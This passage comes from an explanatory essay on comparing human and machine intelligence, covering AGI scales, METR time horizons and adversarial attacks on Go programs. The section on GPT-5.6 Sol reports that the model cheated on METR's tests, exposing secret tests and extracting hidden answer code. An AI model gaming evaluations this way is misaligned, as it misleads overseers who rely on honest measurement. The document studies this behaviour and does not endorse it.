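| Model C | 100 | 40 | 140 |

Among the people, the vocabulary and maze tests correlate perfectly, and either one ranks them in the same order as the total score. The same is true among the models. Across all six, however, the correlation is about −0.71, because every model beats every person at vocabulary and loses to every person at mazes. The best person and the best model tie at 140 only because the tests count equally, and better statistics within each group would not show how to weight the tests.

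Haznitrama and colleagues found signs that real people and models differ in this way. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people, which involve finding the missing piece of a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Eleven people took the box and card tests, and nine took a written version of the pattern test.

In the box test, people scored about 0.98 out of 1 when they could see the full record, and lower when they had to remember which boxes they had opened. The models always had the record, but several scored close to zero on the harder version with images. GPT-5's score in one condition rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when a written description accompanied the image, although the description added no new information. On the pattern test, people averaged about 43 or 44 per cent with written symbols, depending on the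 answer format, while an earlier study found that people averaged 81 per cent with pictures. Models generally did better with text than with pictures.

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the tests that were hard for people were also hard for each model. The typical agreement between two people was 0.79, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relation. Gemini 3 Pro matched that figure, GPT-5 reached 0.72, and the other eight models were near zero or below it. Even so, the models' overall scores on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. A general score can therefore predict how one model will compare with another on a human test without showing where a person would rank among them.

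The human samples were tiny, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The two models whose difficulties resembled those of humans were among the strongest. If stronger models continue to show this resemblance, a common scale could become more reasonable than it was for these models.

### Levels of AGI

Researchers can construct a scale instead of waiting for a natural one. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes grading systems by how they compare with people on each task and by how many kinds of task they can do.

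| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A narrow system can reach a high level in its own field. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a table that lists the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow systems at Level 4. A general system must reach a level's threshold on most of a wide range of tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) places the general systems of about 2024 only at Level 1 on this scheme.

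With percentiles, unlike averages, nobody has to decide how many points at chess are worth a point at translation, because each task has only a threshold to pass. Someone still has to list the tasks, and a system that has to pass only "most" of them can reach a level while failing badly at a few.

The standard of "skilled adults" is higher than it may seem, because the comparison group changes with the task. Morris and colleagues compare a system's English writing, for example, with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose a system performs at the median of programmers, translators, accountants and tax lawyers, and its designer is an excellent programmer with no training in the other three fields. She does better than the system at programming and worse in the other three, so a system rated only "Competent" could outdo its creator at most tasks and still be worse at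 the work that produced it.

Only Level 5 guarantees that a system outperforms every individual human creator, and only on the tasks that count towards that level. It does not guarantee that the system outperforms a team. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises another problem, raised by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which is that Morris and colleagues class every system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer five grades of breadth. That seems right, because a system that can do half of all office work has little in common with a chess program.

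### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a percentage instead of a level. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and depth of its thinking. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis. The theory places general ability, or *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. The paper adapts ten broad abilities for machines and gives each 10 per cent of the total score.

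| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The weights do affect how far GPT-5 is from a person. GPT-5 would score 90 per cent if only the first four abilities counted, with equal weights, and 30 per cent if only working memory, the two kinds of long-term memory and vision counted.

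A system scores 100 per cent only if it gets full marks for every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues say that full marks represent a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree would not be enough. Many people, including many engineers, would presumably score less than 100. A system could therefore outscore its creator well before it qualified as an AGI, but finding the score at which this happens would require testing the creator. The scale also stops at 100, with mathematics capped at 10 points, so a system that could prove theorems beyond any mathematician would get the same mathematics score as one that had mastered school algebra and calculus.

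Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can be misleading. For example, a system could score 90 per cent but be unable to store any long-term memories, so it would have to relearn the details of a job every time. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores. If the weakest ability set the score, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero.

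The long history of the theory of human intelligence supports the list of abilities better than it supports the score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with fixing its ten areas in advance, so that no developer can pass by excelling at a favourable few. But it treats adapting the tests to machines and choosing the weights as separate, later decisions that the research on people does not justify. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* adds that existing efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance.

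### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single index. Its statistical model assigns a capability *C* to each AI model and a difficulty *D* to each benchmark, and predicts the score as

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *s* describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent. Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. It can then compare two models that took different benchmarks, as long as other models connect them by taking some of each.

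GPT-4 scores 125.8 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the organisation's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. The scale is a convention, which Epoch AI set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Astra's score is about a third higher than GPT-4's, but this doesn't mean Astra is a third more capable, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

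The index includes no people, so no score on it shows that a model has surpassed a person. Adding people would take more than giving them the benchmarks, because a single capability score might not fit their results. Suppose that *s* is 0.1 and that two benchmarks have difficulties of 120 and 160. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 88 per cent on the easier one and 12 per cent on the harder one. Now suppose a person scores 12 per cent on the benchmark that models find easier and 88 per cent on the other. Her first score implies a capability of 100 and her second implies 180. The average of these, 140, would predict the reverse of her actual scores.

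When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best models found its games nearly impossible, but many untrained people could manage them. The index works for AI models because their scores on different tests correlate strongly. Studies of common factors are good evidence for that correlation, but nobody has shown that people's scores fit the same equation.

### Ability profiles

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give each of 15 language models a profile of 18 scores instead of a single total. They rate the demands of each test question on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and knowledge in various fields. A model's score on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

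A profile shows who is likely to do better at a particular job, which is often what people want to know. Suppose a designer is at level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in legal knowledge, and her system is at levels 3 and 5. The system will probably do better at checking a routine contract, which takes a lot of legal knowledge and little reasoning. The designer will probably do better at a logic puzzle that requires no legal knowledge. Neither prediction requires deciding how much legal knowledge is worth compared with reasoning.

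Zhou and colleagues tested the approach by predicting whether a model would answer individual questions correctly. Their ratings gave better predictions than methods that used only the text of the questions, especially on new kinds of task. The profiles still depend on human choices. The researchers chose the 18 scales and wrote the rules that a language model used to rate the questions, so an ability that nobody thought to include would not appear. But these choices are easier to inspect than a weight inside a total, and readers can look at only the scales they care about.

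### Is there a single scale at all?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any single scale of intelligence would be arbitrary, even with better methods. They treat intelligence as the use of information to achieve goals in environments, a definition close to Legg and Hutter's. There are many possible goals and environments, and no single correct way to sort them into types or weight the types. One set of choices might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible set would give a very different number. They call AI "strange intelligence" because its mixture of strengths and weaknesses is unlike the human one, so neither a bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to show whether a system has general ability.

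Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument works against any exact score for a person and a machine with different strengths, but it does not rule out every comparison. They say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, and arbitrary weights do not change the ranking when one party dominates, as GPT-5 dominates GPT-4. They also say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities correlate weakly, so strong correlations across very different tasks, in people and machines together, would weaken their case. The studies so far have found strong correlations among machines, mostly on written tests.

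Pinker defends *g* as a measure of how people differ but considers it irrelevant to AI. He compares it to an overall rating for cars. A car with a better engine may well have a better sound system too, but the rating does not explain how engines work, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extending it. He wants an account of particular mechanisms. This objection fits language models less neatly than people, because researchers can change one thing about a model and see many scores change. Ilić and Gignac cite an experiment with Google's PaLM 2 in which larger versions did better across 27 benchmarks, though not by the same amount on each. Size is one known cause of general improvement among models, but it does not help rank a person against them because a person has no parameter count.

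Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have mocked the idea of one device for sending messages, playing music and doing hard calculations. General-purpose computers turned out to do all of these. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that very different abilities cannot have a common basis, but it does not show that those abilities can be measured on a common scale. One computer can have more memory and another a faster processor, and which is better depends on the work. Pinker grants that meeting a real Superman would convince a sceptic, but he thinks that such a meeting will almost certainly never happen.

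Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. He later supported this with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, they can form 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> patterns, and the number of possible rules for answering yes or no to each pattern is 2 raised to the power of that number. LeCun estimated that describing all the connections in a brain would take about 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, so brains can carry out at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> of these rules, a vanishingly small fraction of the total.

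Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable if they have enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they mostly disagreed about words, and that he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

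Neither argument provides a way to rank a person against a machine. LeCun's calculation gives patternless rules the same weight as useful ones, as the no-free-lunch theorems do, and any computer of realistic size, like the brain, can carry out only a tiny fraction of all the rules. If brains and AI models can both in principle learn anything computable, they are equally general in Hassabis's sense and differ in how much time and data each needs for a given task. Test results could not settle LeCun's objection to the word "general", and he has long expected machines to surpass people. Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system with only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity.

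In a *Nature* commentary of February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every possible task, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability, since no person meets all those standards. Their evidence is the breadth and depth of what current models do, which people also use to judge one another's intelligence. They cite a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time.

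Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 only 57 per cent a few months earlier. The two groups could agree about almost everything the model did and still disagree about whether it had reached the human level, because Hendrycks and colleagues require a full set of human abilities, while Chen and colleagues require only enough of them. Chen and colleagues also don't need a single scale. A novelist and an engineer both have general intelligence in their sense, even if neither can be ranked above the other, and a system can have it in the same way.

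A larger version of Haznitrama and colleagues' comparison could help to show whether one scale fits both people and machines. Researchers would give the same varied questions to thousands of people and hundreds of models, and check whether the questions that are hard for one group are also hard for the other. If the order of difficulty matched, a single score would mean much the same thing for a person as for a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would probably expect it not to match, since they think people will keep some advantages for as long as human brains and AI systems are built differently. If they are wrong, and a system comes to match people at everything anyone cares to test, a single scale will be unnecessary for comparing the two.

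## How do speed, cost, reliability and rare failures change the result?

A person and a machine can get the same score on a test even if one takes an hour and the other a week. Most people would want to know that before deciding which was more intelligent. An employer would also ask what each cost and how often each got something badly wrong. Taking any of these into account can reverse a ranking, even if the tasks stay the same.

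### Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, from a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom estimates that a simulated human brain running a million times faster than a real one could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. But a person given the same thousand years might come up with all the same ideas.

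Suppose a creator makes a faster copy of her own mind. The copy will beat her at almost anything that takes thought if both have an hour, but they should tie if both do the same amount of thinking. Ashby removed this kind of advantage by requiring his chess machine and its designer to look the same distance ahead, three moves.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) argues that the effect of speeding up a mind depends on whether its surroundings speed up too. If both speed up by the same factor, the mind's behaviour changes only in pace, and nobody could tell without an outside clock. If only the mind speeds up, it can think for longer about each thing it observes, so its decisions should improve. But the world then seems slower to the mind, which gets less new information for each hour of thought it experiences. A sped-up copy of the creator might spend what feels like years waiting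 for the result of one laboratory experiment.

Hutter also asked whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both always give the same answers, and suggested that it need not be. This seems right for noughts and crosses, where the best strategy is easy to learn and can't be improved, so two perfect players can differ only in speed. But he thought it hard to draw a clear line in general, since many programs find better answers when they have more time. Making such a program faster therefore improves its answers when there is a deadline.

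Some minds gain little from extra time. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) repeats the AI researcher Toby Walsh's argument that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. The dog has no method that more time would improve. But a weak human player can search through every line of play, so with enough speed and memory she would beat the world champion.

### Time and money

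In an invented example, a person can solve up to 60 of 100 puzzles, working at six an hour and charging $60 an hour. A program can solve 40 of the puzzles within an hour, at $15 each, but never solves the rest.

| Limit | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, any budget | 6 | 40 |
| One hour and $300 | 6 | 20 |
| $300, any amount of time | 30 | 20 |
| Ten hours, any budget | 60 | 40 |

The program wins when time is short, but the person wins when there is plenty of time, whether or not money is short. Anyone who says that the program is better at these puzzles has to specify the time limit and the budget.

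METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for a reversal of this kind in July 2026. It defined an AI agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and human experts achieve the same improvement (METR, 2026). The agent does better below that budget and people do better above it. The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

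METR interviewed two prolific contestants, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent of speed. At $150 an hour that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then had several models try to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR reran their final versions, because training times vary by chance and the two models had kept lucky results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The horizons ranged from nothing to about $3,300. At METR's rate for human work, $10,000 would buy a speed gain of about 4 per cent.

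An agent that beats people on a small budget can still lose to them on a large one, even with repeated runs. METR explains this by comparing finding improvements to picking apples. If an agent can reach only certain kinds of improvement, further runs find less and less once those run out, while people can still reach the others.

The human figure is very rough. Experiments also made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to expensive hardware. METR doubted that cheaper runs would have raised the largest gains much. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder points out. METR expects that agents will eventually stop falling behind as the budget grows, at which point the expenditure horizon will no longer be well defined.

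Machines seem to be far cheaper than people on work they can already do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks for roughly 3 per cent of the human cost, even when the tasks are long enough that the models succeed only half the time. The speedrun result is compatible with this, because the agents seem to have been unable to make most of the improvements that people were still finding there, at any budget METR tried.

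### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses estimates. A model then attempts each task six times.

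METR next fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from a task's length. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, the curve has the form

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which the chance is 0.8.

Suppose one model has a horizon of 8 hours and a *b* of 1, and another has a horizon of 4 hours and a *b* of 3.

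| Required success | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 52 minutes |

The first model can sometimes do much longer tasks, but the second is better for anyone who needs the work to be right nearly every time.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a graph of 50 per cent success does not address reliability at all, and he wants figures for 95 or 99 per cent. METR has answered such requests by saying that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It does publish 80 per cent horizons, which have grown at a similar rate.

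A system that succeeds half the time is more useful when its failures are easy to spot. A programmer with good automatic checks can throw away a bad attempt and ask for another, but a patient can't do that with a bad operation. Even when checking is easy, trying again may not help, because a system can fail the same task every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

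A time horizon also doesn't directly show whether a model is better than a person. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task's listed length doesn't reflect how many people failed. If half of the professionals gave up on eight-hour tasks, a model that completed half of those tasks would match the group. The professionals were also new to the tasks, and METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts who already know the project, as a system's own engineers would know their own code.

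In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

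### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting a bug or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions to expose the secret tests that METR would use to mark the final one. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

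Sol's horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts attempts in which a model cheats as failures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. If those attempts count as successes, Sol is far ahead of both.

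Each rule measures something slightly different. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure measures performance fairly, because someone who wants honest work from Sol gets nothing useful from that attempt. It may understate capability, though, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks properly without the shortcut. Leaving the attempts out avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes credits Sol with skill at software tasks when it showed skill at defeating the test, which is a worrying ability but not one METR had set out to measure.

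METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.

Recent horizons are uncertain even without cheating. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and that a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy". The model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. METR now describes any figure above 16 hours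 as unreliable with its existing tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results that METR published in November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

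The writer Ramez Naam thinks that horizons on such benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures that companies have released about their own staff's use of AI to estimate the length of task at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. He puts it at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's professionals were new to the tasks, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work, and METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

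Another way to change the conditions is to make a model answer without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports such a test of Astra, on a different set of tasks, and estimates its 50 per cent horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would reach about 30 minutes under these conditions by the end of the decade.

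### Go programs with a hidden weakness

Some failures are so rare in ordinary use that they would not show up in an average or a time horizon. The clearest example is from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo is a free Go program that even top professionals normally cannot beat.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained solely to beat the Go program KataGo. They won more than 97 per cent of their games when KataGo played at superhuman settings, and about 72 per cent when it searched far more positions before each move. The programs were not good at Go in general, and they lost easily to human amateurs whom KataGo can beat.

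In the most effective attack, the attacker lures the program into forming a ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring loosely, and captures it. The attack is slow. In one game against Leela Zero, another leading program, the frame of the ring was in place by move 41 and the loose encirclement was complete by move 133, but the capture came only at move 237. The attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

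People can learn this method. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero while each examined about 100,000 positions per move. The same player won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, and beat it in one game after giving it a nine-stone head start, the sort of handicap a master gives a beginner.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained a new attacker against a version from May 2024 and still won 56 per cent of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The attacker won less often when KataGo searched more. It also won less often than the original attackers had against the undefended program, so the training helped. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack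 and defence, and a different kind of neural network, but newly trained attackers defeated both.

Whether KataGo is "superhuman" depends on how we combine its wins and losses. In an invented example, a program and a professional each play ordinary opponents and one amateur who knows the program's weakness.

| Chance of winning | Program | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Against ordinary opponents | 99% | 90% |
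| Against the amateur who knows the weakness | 7% | 98% |
| Average, if the amateur plays 1 game in 100 | 98.1% | 90.1% |
| Worst case | 7% | 90% |

On average the program is clearly better than the professional, and it stays ahead until the amateur plays 9 per cent of the games. In the worst case the professional is clearly better. An average is the right guide if opponents turn up by chance, but a poor one if they can choose whom to play and know how to make the program fail, because a failure that was once very rare can then happen in most games.

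The worst case depends on which opponents are included. If a second copy of the program is one of them, the professional might beat it once in a hundred games. Her worst result would then be 1 per cent, against 7 per cent for the program, which puts the program ahead again. The professional is therefore more robust only against human opponents.

A system's creator is well placed to exploit such a weakness. She may lose every ordinary game to her own program, but she has its code, can train other programs to attack it, and can study how they win. If she learns their method, she can beat a program that would defeat every professional, even though her general standard of play has barely changed.

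## Does doing better mean knowing more or being more skilled?

When a pupil begins to beat her chess teacher, people say she has become the better player, but they do not usually say she knows more about chess. The teacher may still remember more openings and explain mistakes more clearly. People ordinarily distinguish between playing well, knowing a lot and teaching well, and a person can be ahead in one and behind in the others.

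The pupil's wins are hers even though her teacher trained her, so by the same standard a chess program that beats its programmers is the better player. But people assume that a pupil knows she is playing a game, wants to win, and could explain at least some of her moves, while for a program each of these needs its own evidence.

### Ryle's chess players

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that philosophers had paid too much attention to knowledge of facts, such as knowing that bishops move diagonally, and too little to know-how, such as knowing how to play chess. He imagined a clever player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, tactic and trick he can think of. The opponent may memorise and recite them all but still play stupidly, because he does not see which one matters in a given position or how to apply it.

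Ryle argued that an act can be intelligent without prior thinking, so a good player need not consider a rule before following it. Considering a rule can itself be done well or badly, since the player has to pick the relevant one out of hundreds. If doing that intelligently required considering another rule first, that step would require a third rule, and so on, and no intelligent act could ever begin.

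He took a second version from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but does not see that one follows from the other. His teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still does not see that the conclusion follows. More truths will not help him, because he lacks the ability to draw the inference.

For Ryle, programmers could know every fact ever written about chess and still be less intelligent players than their own program. He would probably have asked how the program came to play well, though, because he distinguished drill from training. A circus seal drilled in complicated tricks can perform them perfectly without using intelligence. A recruit who is trained to shoot and read maps also learns to notice and correct his own mistakes, and so can "better his instructions". A program that replays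 stored moves is like the seal, while Samuel's checkers program is closer to the recruit because it corrected its own weights.

### Is know-how knowledge of facts?

Most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction for decades. Then Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued in *Knowing How* that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. Part of their case comes from grammar. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one. Similarly, they argued, someone who knows how to make pasta knows, of at least one way, that she could make it that way.

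They answered the regress by denying that people must consider a fact before using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door. She uses her knowledge that this opens the door without thinking about it, so the regress never starts. Ryle's defenders reply that his objection was narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he was objecting to the idea that people must consult recipes or instructions to guide what they do. If so, the door example doesn't undermine his argument.

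The stupid chess player is a harder case for Stanley and Williamson, because he has the facts but cannot play. The same problem arises when a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, truthfully, that she could swim that way too. She believes him, but she would still sink. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson's view say she knows the fact in the wrong form, and that a swimmer knows it under a "practical mode of presentation". Many critics find this phrase obscure. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese tries to make it clearer by comparing practical knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps the system can already carry out.

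On this account, the programmers of a winning chess program are in the beginner's position. They can point to the code and truthfully say that it is a way to win at chess, but unlike the program, they cannot carry out the steps in the time a game allows. But the program has know-how in Stanley and Williamson's sense only if it knows facts. If it has no beliefs, and knowing a fact requires believing it, the program beats its programmers by ability alone.

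Ryle thought that know-how comes in degrees but knowledge of a fact does not. If so, "knows more" would be the wrong way to describe a better player. Pavese replies that one person can know a better answer to a question than another person does. On this view, a program that plays better than its programmers would know a better answer to the question of how to win.

Both sides agree that being able to do something is not enough for knowing how to do it. Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes that her smoking does it. Joe does not mind the smoke, but he hates how she taps the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing. She can annoy him reliably, but she does not know how to, apparently because she cannot do it intentionally. A chess program is less like Susie than a sceptic might think. It compares moves by how likely they are to win and rejects the worse ones, so its wins are not a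 side effect of something else. This is much more like trying to win than Susie's tapping is like trying to annoy Joe.

The difference between kinds of know-how also matters when people claim credit for a machine's play. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, accept that none of AlphaGo's programmers could beat it at Go. But people later built AlphaGo Zero, which beat the original program 100 games to 0. Maguire, Moser and Maguire argue that as long as humanity can improve on the best program, humanity "must know something about the game of Go that the software does not".

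Building a better Go program does not require knowing more about Go. The developers of AlphaGo Zero knew how to build a program that learns the game better, but they gave it less human knowledge of Go than its predecessor had. It learned by playing against itself and never studied human games. A coach can likewise know how to train faster runners without knowing anything about running that the runners do not.

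### Truth, belief and reliability

Philosophers usually hold that a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, and she has a good justification for the belief or formed it by a reliable method. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time but does not know it. These conditions for knowledge are much easier to meet than the ones for Alexander's idealised agents.

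An encyclopedia contains many truths, and careful editors make it reliable, but one reason to deny that it knows anything is that it has no beliefs. Ryle suggests another reason. He imagined having once worked out the distance from Oxford to Henley and still being able to recite it from a list, but being unable to use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village near Henley. He compared information that someone can recite but not use to the contents of a museum, and usable information to the contents of a workshop. An encyclopedia can't use the information it contains, so that information is like the contents of a museum.

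A calculator works out new results and is far more reliable than most encyclopedias. But few people would say it knows that 7 × 8 is 56, because it does nothing else with the result and has no beliefs about numbers. A device can still give people knowledge that it doesn't have itself. A person who uses a calculator can come to know the answer, and the calculator's reliability is part of what justifies her belief.

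Language models are harder to classify. They can sometimes combine facts learned from different writers, which puts them nearer the workshop. Their reliability varies widely by subject, and a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one. Researchers including Adam Kalai of OpenAI argued in 2025 that models guess partly because training and tests reward a lucky guess more than saying "I don't know".

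Suppose a model answers all of 1,000 medical questions and gets 900 right. A doctor whose textbook was in the model's training data answers 710, gets 700 right, and says she does not know the rest. The model gives more correct answers, but only 90 per cent of its answers are right, compared with almost 99 per cent of hers. If knowledge requires a method that is right at least 95 per cent of the time, the doctor knows 700 answers and the model knows none.

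That conclusion depends on treating all the questions as one group. If all 100 of the model's mistakes are among 200 questions about drug doses, it is perfectly reliable on the other 800 and knows more than the doctor. Philosophers have no agreed rule for how finely to divide a method before measuring its reliability, so they can accept every score here and still disagree about who knows more.

Whether a language model believes anything is more disputed. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that advanced models have beliefs, knowledge and intentions. They observe that models answer questions and make suggestions, and argue that answering a question implies knowing the answer, which in turn implies believing it. They reject the objection that a model "just" predicts words, because a low-level description of a system does not settle whether the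 system has beliefs.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc took the opposite view in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2025. They hold that language models complete patterns in language without forming beliefs or a model of the world. They argue that a plausible answer gives the reader a feeling of knowing, even though the model produced it without making a judgement.

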